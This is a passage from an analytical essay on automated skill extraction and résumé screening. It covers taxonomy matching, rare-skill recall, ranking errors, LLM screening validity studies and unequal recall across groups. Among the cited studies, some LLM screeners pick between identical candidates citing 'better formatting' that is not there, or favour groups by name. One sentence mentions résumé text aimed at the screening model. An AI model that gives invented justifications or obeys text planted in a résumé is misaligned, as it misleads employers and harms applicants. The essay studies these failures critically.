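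De Santo and colleagues tested how well software can match ESCO's synonyms to the right entry. They took 200 alternative labels in each of 22 languages and translated them into English. An encoder then found the three closest main labels, and GPT-4 chose one. The choice was right for 84.5% of the English labels, 73.0% of the French, 54.5% of the Romanian and 50.0% of the Estonian. Most of the Estonian errors came from the encoder, which included the right entry among its three candidates only 60% of the time. Some of the errors may come from ESCO itself, because the test counts every alternative label as a true synonym.

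ESCO's main labels overlap too. Annotators who labelled 111 ads for Decorte and colleagues grouped the labels that suited a sentence equally well, and the groups averaged 2.3 labels. One group held "data models", "create data models" and "design database scheme". If the extractor returns the first for the ad and the second for the résumé, a tool that compares exact entries will report a missing skill. The filter for redundant labels described in the last section could make this worse, because it might keep "machine learning" for the ad and "utilise machine learning" for the résumé. Comparing groups of equivalent labels would avoid the problem, but would require someone to define the groups.

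### Skills that applicants show without listing

The Munich study of 300 technical CVs by Azamnouri and colleagues found that candidates mostly don't put their soft skills in the skills section. Counting each skill once per CV, the language model found 1,354 soft skills. Only 347 of them appeared in a dedicated skills section, while the other 1,007 appeared only elsewhere, a ratio of about three to one. The proportion varies a lot by skill:

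| Soft skill | CVs that show it | In a skills section | Only elsewhere in the CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 77 | 3 | 74 (96%) |
| Mentoring | 59 | 3 | 56 (95%) |
| Leadership | 115 | 14 | 101 (88%) |
| Collaboration | 184 | 41 | 143 (78%) |
| Communication | 103 | 47 | 56 (54%) |
| Analytical ability | 32 | 21 | 11 (34%) |

People list general qualities such as communication in the skills section, but describe specific ones, such as leading a team, under the job where they used them. Software that read only the skills section would find leadership in 14 of the 115 CVs that show it. Yet leadership is one of the clearest differences between experienced and junior candidates in this sample. It appeared in 47% of CVs from people with at least five years' experience and in 24% of the others.

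Azamnouri and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that keyword matching can't detect about three-quarters of this evidence. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because their "narrative" category covers everything outside the skills section, whatever the wording. One of their own examples is the phrase "Maintained positive communication with product owners", and a CV summary they reproduce mentions "demonstrated leadership". A keyword search of the whole document would find both. It would miss a line like "Guided four new engineers through their first release", which shows mentoring without using the word. The study doesn't separate the two cases.

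Extraction errors could also inflate the ratio of described to listed soft skills. If all of the model's roughly 420 wrong extractions were in the narrative group, where judgement is hardest, 587 described skills would remain against 347 listed ones, or 1.7 to one. Candidates would still describe soft skills more often than they list them.

Those wrong extractions also illustrate the opposite risk, that software credits people with skills they lack. An interviewer may discover that kind of error. Nobody interviews an applicant whom the software filtered out because it missed a skill, so I expect employers to notice wrongly credited skills far more often than missed ones.

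In a job ad, by contrast, every inferred skill becomes another requirement. Inferring unstated requirements, as Chen and colleagues do, is sensible for measuring demand across a labour market, but in a hiring tool it could hurt applicants. If the extractor inferred "accounting software" from "reconcile bank accounts" in the wholesaler's ad, the ad would have six requirements instead of five, and Dana's three matches would cover 50% of them instead of 60%. To match the sixth, she would need the extractor to make the same inference from her résumé.

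Some CVs contain nothing from which to infer unstated skills. The model found no soft skills in 38 of the 300 CVs, including 30% of those from junior machine-learning engineers. Azamnouri and colleagues stress that they measured what candidates write, not what they can do. They also suggest that senior people may have become better at describing skills they already had.

### A skill that appears in one ad in a thousand

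Nobody has enough labelled examples of most skills. Decorte and colleagues had 111 ads annotated, which took about half an hour per ad and yielded 8,471 labels. Even if every label had been for a different skill, more than 5,000 of ESCO's skills would have had no example.

Rarity also makes accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, a misleading score. Suppose 10 of 10,000 ads ask for a particular skill. System A always answers "no" and is 99.9% accurate. System B finds 8 of the 10 but wrongly reports the skill in 20 other ads, so it is only 99.78% accurate.

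| | Right answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9,990 | 99.90% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 9,978 | 99.78% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

System A has the higher accuracy and is useless.

Training pushes a model towards System A. A typical classifier outputs a probability, and until it can tell the ads apart, its best estimate for every ad is the skill's frequency, 0.001. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so it always predicts "no". To get a "yes", the words in an ad have to raise the odds about a thousandfold, from 1 to 999 to even, and the model has only ten examples from which to learn which words do that. Common skills such as teamwork start with much better odds and have plenty of examples, so the model predicts them readily but hardly ever predicts rare ones.

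The same thing can happen one step earlier, when a filter decides which sentences contain any skill. In *Cross-Lingual Sentence-Level Skill Identification in English and Danish Job Advertisements*, Musazade, Zhang and Mezei trained two language models on 778 Danish sentences, most of which contained no skill. One of them, ESCOXLM-R, labelled every test sentence "no skill", so it was right 79% of the time without finding a single skill. The same ESCO-trained model led on all but one of the six collections of job ads compared earlier, so starting with a strong model doesn't prevent this failure.

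The collapse might have been avoided, since the other model, RemBERT, found 54% of the skill sentences after training on the same data, and the team had tried only a few training settings. More training data solved most of the problem, even though it was in English. After training on some 17,000 English sentences, 61% of which contained a skill, ESCOXLM-R found 91% of the Danish skill sentences, with a precision of 0.75. Adding the Danish sentences to the training data raised precision to 0.81 but lowered the share found to 85%. The English-only version may be the better filter for a hiring tool, because a later step can reject a sentence wrongly marked as containing a skill but can't recover a skill sentence that the filter discarded.

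Musazade and colleagues also examined which words drove the correct predictions, and often these weren't the skills. For "You are proficient in Python and English", the strongest signals came from "You", part of "proficient", "in" and "English", but not "Python". Relying on surrounding words could help with rare skills in ads, since "proficient in" marks a requirement whatever word comes next. Résumés offer fewer such cues, and a line that reads only "Excel, SPSS" has none. However, the model did respond to the skills themselves in one sentence made up only of programming terms.

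### Measuring what a classifier misses

Recall, the share of required skills that the software finds, is hard to measure because each ad requires very few of the skills it is checked against. ESCO lists about 14,000 skills, so testing a classifier on 1,000 ads means checking 14 million pairs of one ad and one skill. If a typical ad requires 20 skills, only one pair in 700 is a match. An expert who checked 1,000 random pairs would expect to find one or two matches, too few to estimate recall.

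In *Evaluating ESCO skill classifiers* (Statistical Journal of the IAOS, 2025), Marconi, Baer and colleagues designed a test for skill classifiers and applied it to three of them, using Luxembourg ads for IT and finance jobs. They sampled both ads and skills and had experts judge the resulting pairs. They used stratified sampling, dividing the pairs into groups and drawing from each one separately. This method can take more pairs from groups where experts are likely to answer "yes", then weight the answers by each group's true size so that the totals are right. They also used bootstrapping, which recalculates the scores on many random redraws of the data, to see how far the results depended on the particular sample.

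In Marconi and colleagues' study, overall accuracy was acceptable, but it nearly always is when most of the correct answers are "no". The classifiers mainly failed by missing skills that an ad required, and less often by reporting skills that it didn't. The Turkish tests had similar results. Hiring consultants accepted most of the skills the system returned, but it missed many others.

Simple text matching was also competitive with methods based on language models. This is less surprising for IT and finance than it would be for care work, because IT and finance ads name a lot of software, and matching against a list finds product names easily. The result may not hold for language models released since the study. The classifiers found partly different skills, so a simple improvement could be to run two of them and keep every skill that either one finds. This can't lower recall, but it also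 combines the false skills from both.

### Skills that the taxonomy lacks

A classifier that matches text to a taxonomy can't return a skill the taxonomy doesn't list. De Santo and colleagues give prompt engineering as an example of a skill that appeared in ads before it was in ESCO. They searched for others in 18 million ads from 28 European countries. Software proposed terms that appeared in similar contexts to ESCO skills but looked different from every existing label. GPT-4 then removed terms that weren't skills, and labour-market experts from each country reviewed the rest, accepting 3,552 of 4,941 candidates (72%).

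The project's count of 3,552 includes new phrasings of old skills as well as new skills, and the same skill could appear on several countries' lists because each list had its own review. ESCO may therefore lack fewer than 3,552 skills. The figure is still useful evidence about synonyms, because thousands of wordings that employers use were not close matches for any of 98,000 labels.

A job's skills can change while its title stays the same, so occupation lists hide how fast skills change. Chen and colleagues compared the 2018 and 2022 versions of the standard classifications and found 96% of ESCO's occupations unchanged. However, among the O\*NET occupations that they could match one to one, 46% had at least some change in their tasks.

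Updating the taxonomy is the obvious remedy, but it requires human reviewers. De Santo and colleagues' experts each judged up to 400 terms and disagreed with GPT-4 about cases such as "programming", which one expert found too broad to be a skill. Placing the accepted terms is also a problem. The project instructed GPT-4 to choose one of three existing ESCO entries even when unsure, which is reasonable for suggesting where a new term might belong. But a hiring tool that did the same would treat a new skill as an existing one and count everyone with the existing skill as a match for the new one.

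### What the other remedies gain

Synthetic sentences address imbalance directly by giving every skill the same number of examples. The 2025 text-encoder study reports test scores, as RP@5 percentages, for systems with very different amounts of training data.

| System | Examples per skill, on average | General ads | Technology ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier per skill, sentences found by rules | 365 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
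| Encoder by Clavié and Soulié, synthetic sentences | 40 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| Encoder by Decorte and colleagues (2023), synthetic sentences | 10 | 45.9 | 54.2 |
| Encoder by Decorte and colleagues (2025), same sentences | 10 | 51.1 | 64.0 |

Ten synthetic sentences per skill gave better results than 365 sentences found by rules, and better results than forty. The systems differ in design as well as data, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from balance. The systems in the last two rows used the same sentences, and the ten-point difference between them on technology ads came from a better way of comparing words with skills.

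RP@5 also averages over sentences, so skills that appear often in the test ads dominate the score. An encoder could improve in every row of this table without finding any additional rare skills. I have seen no study that reports scores for rare skills separately after training on balanced data.

Balanced training, in which a model learns as though railway shunting were as common a skill as teamwork, will make the model report shunting too often. Suppose 10 of 10,000 ads ask for shunting, and the model finds 9 of them but also reports the skill in 1% of the other 9,990. That makes about 100 false reports, so only 9 of 109 reports would be right, a precision of 8%. Developers can reduce false reports by raising the cut-off for rare skills, but they lose some of the recall gained from balanced training.

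Examples of how skills are worded can also come from real job ads. The project behind *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* searched 100,000 American job ads for sentences close in meaning to each ESCO skill and added them to that skill's reference texts. The paper's example similarity threshold, 0.9, is strict, which keeps wrong sentences out but also favours wordings that the encoder could already match.

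Knowing which skills are related can also help, because a tool can then give some credit for a near match. For the SKILLMATCH test, Decorte and colleagues searched nearly 32 million American job ads for phrases like "platforms such as Kubernetes, Kafka, or EKS", in which an employer treats several skills as interchangeable. This gave 1,000 related pairs, to which they added 1,000 random pairs. An encoder had to give the two skills in a related pair more similar vectors than the two in a random pair. Encoders were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect encoder would score 1.

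The general-purpose encoder scored 0.876, and further training on 8.2 million pairs of skills that appeared next to each other in other ads raised the score to 0.969. However, random pairs are easy to reject. In a harder test, the software had to pick out a skill's partner from all the other skills in the collection. The score would be 1 if the partner always ranked first and 0.33 if it always ranked third. The further training raised the score on this test from 0.145 to 0.357.

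Related skills aren't always substitutes. One of the pairs is GDPR and CCPA, the European and Californian privacy laws, and an employer in Berlin may not want a CCPA specialist. HTML and CSS, another pair, do different jobs on the same web page. A more cautious tool would use the employer's wording and accept alternatives only where the ad names them. If an ad asks for "Kubernetes, Kafka, or EKS", any one of the three would meet the requirement. An extractor that turned the phrase into three separate requirements would wrongly mark an applicant with one of these skills as missing the other two.

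## What does an extraction error do to a candidate's rank?

A missed skill can put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one, and at the recall that extractors reach on résumés, this would happen often. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how extraction accuracy affects rank, but testing whether matching ranks real applicants correctly is harder because nobody knows the right ranking. Most tests so far examine language models that read whole résumés instead of comparing lists of skills.

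### Seven skills against six

Suppose a job needs eight skills and the software ranks candidates by how many of them it finds. Candidate A has seven and candidate B has six, so perfect extraction would put A first. Now suppose the software finds each skill a candidate has independently, with probability 0.74, which is the recall Azamnouri and colleagues measured for soft skills in technical CVs.

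The chance that the software finds exactly k of A's seven skills is

P(k) = C(7, k) × 0.74^k × 0.26^(7 − k)

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k skills out of seven. The formula for B has six in place of seven. B outranks A whenever the software finds more of B's skills than of A's, so

P(B ahead) = sum over b of P(it finds b of B's skills) × P(it finds fewer than b of A's)

The most common way for B to outrank A is for the software to find all six of B's skills (16%) and five or fewer of A's (58%), which happens 9.5% of the time. Adding the other cases brings B's chance of outranking A to 21%. The two tie another 22% of the time, so A ranks higher only 56% of the time. If the software breaks ties at random, B, the weaker candidate, ranks first in about a third of cases.

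| Recall | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.74 | 56% | 22% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The best tagger reached a recall of about 0.50 on hard skills in English résumés under exact match. Even at a recall of 0.90, candidate A fails to rank ahead of candidate B in a third of cases. The calculation leaves out skills that the software wrongly credits. Those errors help B more, because B lacks two of the required skills and A lacks only one.

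### When misses come together

Real misses aren't independent, and how this affects rank depends on what causes them. Suppose A has all six of B's skills plus one more, and both describe the shared skills in the same words. If the misses come from gaps in a phrase list, the software misses the same shared skills in both résumés, so B can't outrank A. A ranks higher when the software finds the extra skill, which happens in 74% of cases, and ties with B in the other 26%.

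Extraction errors can also be concentrated in a few damaged files. Suppose the software scrambles one résumé in five, roughly the share that Zhu and colleagues found to have multi-column layouts. Let recall be 0.34 on those and 0.84 on the rest, so that the average is still 0.74. B now outranks A in 25% of cases and ties in 18%. When only A's file is scrambled, B outranks A 92% of the time, compared with 15% when both files are clean. The harm falls mostly on the few applicants whose résumé templates the software scrambles.

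A recruiter who reads both résumés carefully can rank A first again, so the error only wastes time. But if 600 people apply and the recruiter has time to read only the top 50 résumés, an error that moves an applicant from 45th place to 60th goes uncorrected. Human readers also overlook skills, as the hospitality students did in their classmates' résumés.

### When one missing skill rejects the applicant

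A strict filter rejects anyone who seems to lack a required skill. A and B would fail it even with perfect extraction. A candidate C who has all eight skills should pass, but will do so only if the software finds every one of them. At a recall of 0.74, C's chance of passing is 0.74^8, or 9%. To pass nine out of ten people like C, the software would have to find each skill 98.7% of the time. If the employer made only two of the eight skills mandatory, C would pass 55% of the time.

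Employers used strict filters well before language models could read résumés. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. They found that 88% of employers thought their systems screened out qualified high-skilled candidates, and 94% thought so for middle-skilled jobs.

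These percentages are employers' opinions, and they sound stronger than the answers behind them. The survey asked only employers whose recruiting software filters or ranks applicants, and it counted "sometimes" as a yes. Between a quarter and a third of employers chose "sometimes". The question was about people who could do the job but didn't fit the exact criteria, so employers could answer yes because of extraction errors or because the software correctly applied badly chosen criteria.

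The survey is better evidence of which filters employers used. It found that 48% of the employers filtered out middle-skilled applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. This filter needs only dates, which résumé software usually reads well, so it would mostly work as designed and still reject someone who had spent seven months caring for a parent.

Job ads made strict filtering worse. When creating a posting for a middle-skilled job, 72% of employers reused the old one or changed it only slightly, so requirements piled up over the years. 47% of business leaders reported that half or fewer of their middle-skilled hires met every requirement in the posting. A filter that enforced the whole list would have rejected many of the people these companies hired. The survey is almost seven years old, and we can't assume its percentages apply to current software, but a long list of requirements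 conflicts with a strict filter in any software.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had no known correct ranking to test against, so they built pairs of résumés for which a definition determines the right answer. A valid screener should prefer a candidate who has all of the other's relevant qualifications plus at least one more, and should prefer neither candidate when their relevant qualifications are the same.

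The team built the pairs in four steps:

1. They collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales, from employers that use Greenhouse.
2. A language model split each description into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé with exactly the required ones.
3. It then wrote weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones.
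4. Nine models compared the résumés two at a time, in random order, and either chose one or abstained.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the résumés, because a model may favour its own prose. The table gives the share of pairs in which the screening model chose the better candidate. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Screening model | Gap of one, Claude's résumés | Gap of one, Gemini's résumés | Gap of three, Claude's résumés | Gap of three, Gemini's résumés |
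|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 73% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 67% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50% | 59% | 86% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 50% | 76% | 88% |

Most errors were abstentions rather than wrong choices. For the median model, abstentions made up 93% of errors. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with wrong choices making up 65% of its errors. GPT-5 chose the better candidate in about 93% of pairs across all gaps, and a tenth of its errors were wrong choices, so it picked the weaker candidate in fewer than 1% of pairs. The rate in the counting example was 21%, but that example assumed that extraction loses a quarter of the skills, while these models read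 complete, clean text.

Castleman and colleagues argue that abstaining is the better way to fail because a person can then review the case, but this requires the employer to have a reviewer. If the software instead breaks the tie at random, it puts the weaker candidate first in half of the abstentions.

Some of the responses counted as errors may be correct. In one pair, one résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, yet seven of eight models abstained. The job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a candidate without a degree could well meet that requirement.

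Where a qualification appeared also mattered. When the only difference was in the summary at the top of the résumé, models chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 83% when it was in the body. Only 28 comparisons were of this kind.

Scores were 6 points lower on average for nurse practitioners than for software engineers. The team also took real résumés that people had posted on Reddit, ten for each of two jobs, and added, removed and reworded text to create the same gaps. On the software engineering résumés, the average fell by 9 points, and individual models scored between 43% and 92%. Because of the editing, even these results may overstate how well the models do on unedited résumés.

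Castleman and colleagues report similar results across prompts, which holds for most of the models, but Gemma 3 12B dropped from 96% to 69% when they reworded the instructions by hand. An employer that edits a vendor's prompt may change its candidate rankings without knowing it.

The design also covers only easy comparisons, where one candidate has everything the other has. Most real applicants don't differ this way. If one knows SQL and the other knows Docker, the definition doesn't rank them, so a model's choice between them is neither right nor wrong by this test.

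### Equally qualified candidates

Castleman and colleagues also built 4,448 pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed in race or gender. They used these pairs to measure group fairness as well as validity. They indicated race or gender either by name or explicitly, such as through an award from a professional association for a demographic group.

When two candidates are equally qualified, a valid screener should abstain every time. On software engineering résumés, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of such pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. Some models' responses described the candidates as equal but still picked one for "better formatting" when the formatting was alike.

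When the models had to choose one candidate from each pair, they picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones. They picked White men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When models could abstain, the gaps depended heavily on the model and the job. For nurse practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black candidate in 37% of pairs and the White candidate in 14%, while Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in 98%. When a man and a woman applied for wind turbine technician jobs, GPT-4o Mini chose the woman in 49% of pairs and the man in 33%.

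The appendix's claim that White software engineers did better than Black ones when models could abstain is unreliable. Its race figures for software engineers are identical to its gender figures in every row, so somebody evidently copied one table into the other.

Names alone made little difference. White men received an unjustified preference in 10% of equal pairs, and candidates from the other three groups in 11% or 12%. With explicit signals, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other groups. If the White men's résumés carried awards written from the same template, the models may have reacted to an unusual award as much as to race or gender.

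### Six ways to ask for a verdict

Roy and colleagues applied the same method to newer models in November 2026. They built 15 versions of a résumé for each of 14 Indian jobs in IT, law, hospital management, medicine and education, 210 in all. One version had exactly the required qualifications, seven lacked one to three of them, and seven added one to three preferred qualifications. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each résumé 20 times.

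Experts in these fields also compared edited résumés with the originals. They agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 judgements, even though the form highlighted the edits. The test therefore scores models on noticing some differences that the experts didn't think mattered.

The team asked for the verdict in six formats: pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which the average verdict got worse after the team removed required qualifications.

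| Model | One removed, pass/fail | One removed, 0–100 score | Three removed, pass/fail | Three removed, 0–100 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

Scores separated candidates much better than pass/fail answers did. This is partly because a résumé that already passes every time can't do better when it gains a skill. But pass/fail answers can also miss the loss of required qualifications. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a backend engineer in all 20 runs even after the team had removed three of them, while its average score for that résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5. A model asked for a yes or no can therefore pass people who lack the skills, the opposite error to that of a strict keyword filter, which rejects people who have them.

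The test for scores is lenient because it counts any drop. Score changes varied a lot in size. For the backend engineer, removing the evidence of SQL, a database language, lowered the score by 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing the evidence of automated testing raised the score from DeepSeek by 2 points.

These edits have the same effect as a parser dropping a line. If a parser misses the second column of a PDF, and with it an applicant's SQL experience, the applicant would lose about 20 points under one model and 4 under the other. Employers should want a model that is more sensitive to qualifications, but that sensitivity also means applicants lose more points when the parser misses one.

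Score cut-offs don't transfer between models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass/fail decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two models. An employer that kept a cut-off of 70 after its vendor changed models could reject many people whom the new model would have shortlisted.

The checklist format should make errors easiest to trace, because the model has to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications. When the evidence for a required qualification was removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the change 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. A recruiter relying on MiniMax-M3's checklist would often see skills marked as present that the résumé doesn't mention.

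### The order of the résumés

In comparisons of two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. The effect was largest for Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Because the models could also declare a tie, Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win doesn't follow. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to win when it came last.

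Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found an effect in the opposite direction in five other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In rankings of four, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. This was at least about as large as any effect of the applicants' names on the same rankings. The study didn't test whether the models picked the better candidate.

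An employer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first or last place has the advantage. It can run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons, or have the model score every résumé separately. Separate scoring removes the order effect, but the employer again has to choose a cut-off unless it only sorts by score.

### The same facts in a different form

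Scoring résumés one at a time doesn't make the result stable. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented two strong, two borderline and two weak candidates for each of 17 occupations. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and the kind of scrambled layout that bad text extraction produces. A program then checked that the rewritten versions kept the original facts.

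The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs, but 30% of its decisions changed when only the presentation changed. Mistral 7B did so in 64% of pairs, and 41% of its decisions changed.

A decision counts as changed here even if it only goes from a tie to a one-point lead, and a fifth of the pairs were equally strong candidates, for whom small shifts are expected. This can explain some of the 30% but not all of it. Chen and Xiao broke down the results by type of change for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Scrambling the layout did the most harm, changing 47% of its decisions. That model was barely better than chance at finding the stronger candidate, so its figures are only an illustration.

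BM25, a standard method that scores a text by the search words it contains, was far steadier. Only 4% of its decisions changed, partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases, but its decisions were correct in only 49% of pairs.

Chen and Xiao tested only small models from around 2024. Larger and newer models did better in the study by Castleman and colleagues, and the strongest models on sale in December 2026 would probably make fewer of these errors, but none of the tests described here includes them. Résumés can also contain text aimed at the model instead of the recruiter, which can distort a ranking however well the model judges candidates.

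### Ranking hundreds of résumés

Recruiters usually have to find a few suitable people among hundreds, which is harder than choosing between two candidates. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* describes a competition that tested this, in which systems had to rank 476 résumés for each of 40 vacancies, in English and in Spanish. Software generated the documents from patterns in real ones, and experts judged which résumés suited which job.

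The score was mean average precision, or MAP. For one vacancy, average precision takes the share of suitable people from the top of the list down to each suitable candidate, then averages those shares. MAP is the mean over all vacancies. If a vacancy has three suitable candidates and they rank first, second and third, its average precision is 1. If the third falls to tenth place, it is (1 + 1 + 3/10) ÷ 3, or 0.77. A recruiter who reads only the top five résumés would never see the candidate in tenth place, although the score is still fairly high.

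The winning team, classum, scored 0.714, against 0.663 for the runner-up, QTPride, and 0.383 for the organisers' baseline. Its score fell only to 0.704 when the vacancy was in English and the résumés were in Spanish. Its system extracted skills and tasks from the vacancy and the résumés, compared them as vectors, and used language models to score and reorder the candidates.

These scores can't be compared with the 96% that Claude Sonnet 4 averaged on pairs, because TalentCLEF's candidates differ in many ways at once and its answers come from experts' judgement instead of a definition.

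The organisers also swapped names and gendered job titles in the résumés and compared the rankings before and after, on a scale where 1 means the ranking did not change. The winning system scored 0.99, QTPride 0.88 and the baseline 0.79. In QTPride's ranking, the swaps still moved some candidates up or down. Because the test changed only one kind of signal, the organisers describe the result as stability, not as proof of fairness.

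## Do extraction errors fall more heavily on some groups?

Extraction errors could fall more heavily on some groups, and even a moderate difference in recall could deprive one group of many interviews. But there seems to be no published study of whether software finds a smaller share of the skills in résumés by women, ethnic minorities, older people, disabled applicants or people writing in a second language. This is the largest gap in the evidence on skill extraction. The indirect evidence covers the skills people list, the wording they use, and how matching software handles jobs done mostly by one gender.

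### Missing more skills without knowing anyone's group

A skill extractor can do worse for a group without any information about who belongs to it, if it learned from text that the group didn't write. Suppose Dana and her colleague Marta prepare the same monthly reports. Dana writes "Built monthly reports in MS Excel and SPSS" on her résumé. Marta, who dislikes boasting and is writing in her second language, puts "Was helping with month papers, tables in computer". A recruiter who knows the job could guess that this means reports and spreadsheets. A phrase list would find neither, and a tagger trained on résumés like Dana's may well miss them too.

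Forster and colleagues warn that a model that rewards assertive self-presentation can extract fewer skills from cautious people and from those writing in a second language. They add that layout, formatting and cultural differences can erase or distort the information in a résumé. For example, someone who follows another country's résumé customs might put their work history in a table that the parser reads in the wrong order.

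A hypothetical case shows how much this could matter. All applicants have the eight skills that a job requires, and the software passes anyone for whom it finds at least six. Its recall is 0.80 for native speakers and 0.65 for second-language writers. If it finds or misses each skill independently, the pass rate at recall r is

pass rate = sum over k = 6, 7, 8 of C(8, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(8 − k)

For native speakers, the three terms are 0.294, 0.336 and 0.168, which add up to about 80%. For second-language writers, they are 0.259, 0.137 and 0.032, or about 43%. The impact ratio is 0.428 ÷ 0.797 = 0.54, even though everyone is fully qualified.

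The employer's cut-off changes the result a great deal:

| Skills the software must find | Pass rate, recall 0.80 | Pass rate, recall 0.65 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 99% | 89% | 0.90 |
| 5 of 8 | 94% | 71% | 0.75 |
| 6 of 8 | 80% | 43% | 0.54 |
| 7 of 8 | 50% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 8 of 8 | 17% | 3% | 0.19 |

Ranking candidates by score instead of applying a cut-off doesn't remove the problem. The candidates for whom the extractor found all eight skills would top the list, and a native speaker would be about five times as likely as a non-native speaker to be among them.

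The impact ratio also depends on how the misses are spread across résumés. Suppose the software reads three-quarters of the second-language résumés as accurately as everyone else's, but misreads the rest and finds only 20% of their skills. Average recall is still 0.65, but the pass rate is now 60% and the impact ratio 0.75. Fewer applicants lose out than when the misses are spread evenly, but those who do have almost no chance of passing.

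### What a direct test would need

To measure unequal recall, researchers would need résumés from both groups, a list of the skills in each résumé, and the extractor's output. Even a small test could detect a large gap. With 50 résumés per group and 24 skills in each, the standard error of the difference in recall would be about 2 percentage points if misses were independent. If misses clustered within résumés and this doubled the standard error, a 15-point gap would still be obvious.

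Comparing error rates between groups is hard because many résumé collections don't record whether the writer has a disability or which language they grew up speaking. The reference labels could also hide a gap, because if annotators overlook the same skills as the software, recall will look better than it is. Asking applicants to check the list of their own skills would help catch these omissions.

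The closest published tests change only the name on a résumé. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed 928,568 summaries that four language models wrote of synthetic résumés, under names that signalled eight combinations of race and gender. Three sentences of each summary had to stick to facts in the résumé, and a fourth assessed how well the person fitted the job. The factual sentences stayed largely stable, and the kinds of task they covered shifted by less than 2 percentage points between names. Most of the variation was in the assessment.

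This is mildly reassuring about names, but the study provides little evidence about unequal recall. Every task description in the résumés came word for word from O\*NET, so all the invented applicants described their work in the same official English. An accurate summary can also leave out a skill.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared résumé summaries on reading ease, reading time and tone, but not on which skills they mentioned. Up to 20% of its statistical tests found a difference when the researchers changed the race a résumé signalled, against 3% for gender. In a separate ranking experiment, which is more relevant here, swapping ten characters for neighbouring keys or replacing the line breaks with spaces sometimes moved the rankings as much as changing the name did. Applicants with dyslexia or limited English make different mistakes from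 these, but the result suggests that surface errors can lower an applicant's rank even when the content is the same.

### Skills that people leave off

Software can find every skill in a résumé and still get an incomplete picture of the person, because people differ in what they choose to list. The best evidence is from *Missing Women in Tech* (Murciano-Goroff, 2021), which used 2015 profiles from a recruiting platform for software engineers. The platform had data on which programming languages candidates had published code in, so these could be compared with the languages they listed. The study covered seven languages and 418,720 candidate-language pairs.

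Women were 3.1 percentage points less likely than men to list a language they had published code in, a gap equal to 11% of the average rate. Experience explained some of this. Among people with similar amounts of code, similar time spent on it and similar acceptance of their work by other programmers, the gap was 2.2 points, or about 8%. Also accounting for education and work history barely changed the gap, which appeared in all seven languages.

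The figures imply that the average candidate listed only about 28% of these languages, partly because most profiles listed no skills, so a filter on listed skills would miss nearly three-quarters of the languages overall. Among people with published code in a required language, the filter would pass women at roughly 0.89 times the men's rate. This gap is much smaller than in the hypothetical case, and an extractor with perfect recall would produce the same gap.

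Murciano-Goroff notes that the study can't show whether women list too few programming languages or men list too many, since there is no agreed amount of experience that justifies claiming a language. Women who publish code may also be unusually committed, so the gap could differ among other applicants.

Other evidence on self-description is weaker. *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (2023) cites earlier research in which women did worse than men when asked to promote themselves. It also notes that men account for most of the technical skills on LinkedIn, but this is weak evidence that men and women list their skills differently, because more men work in technical jobs.

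### Résumé wording and group membership

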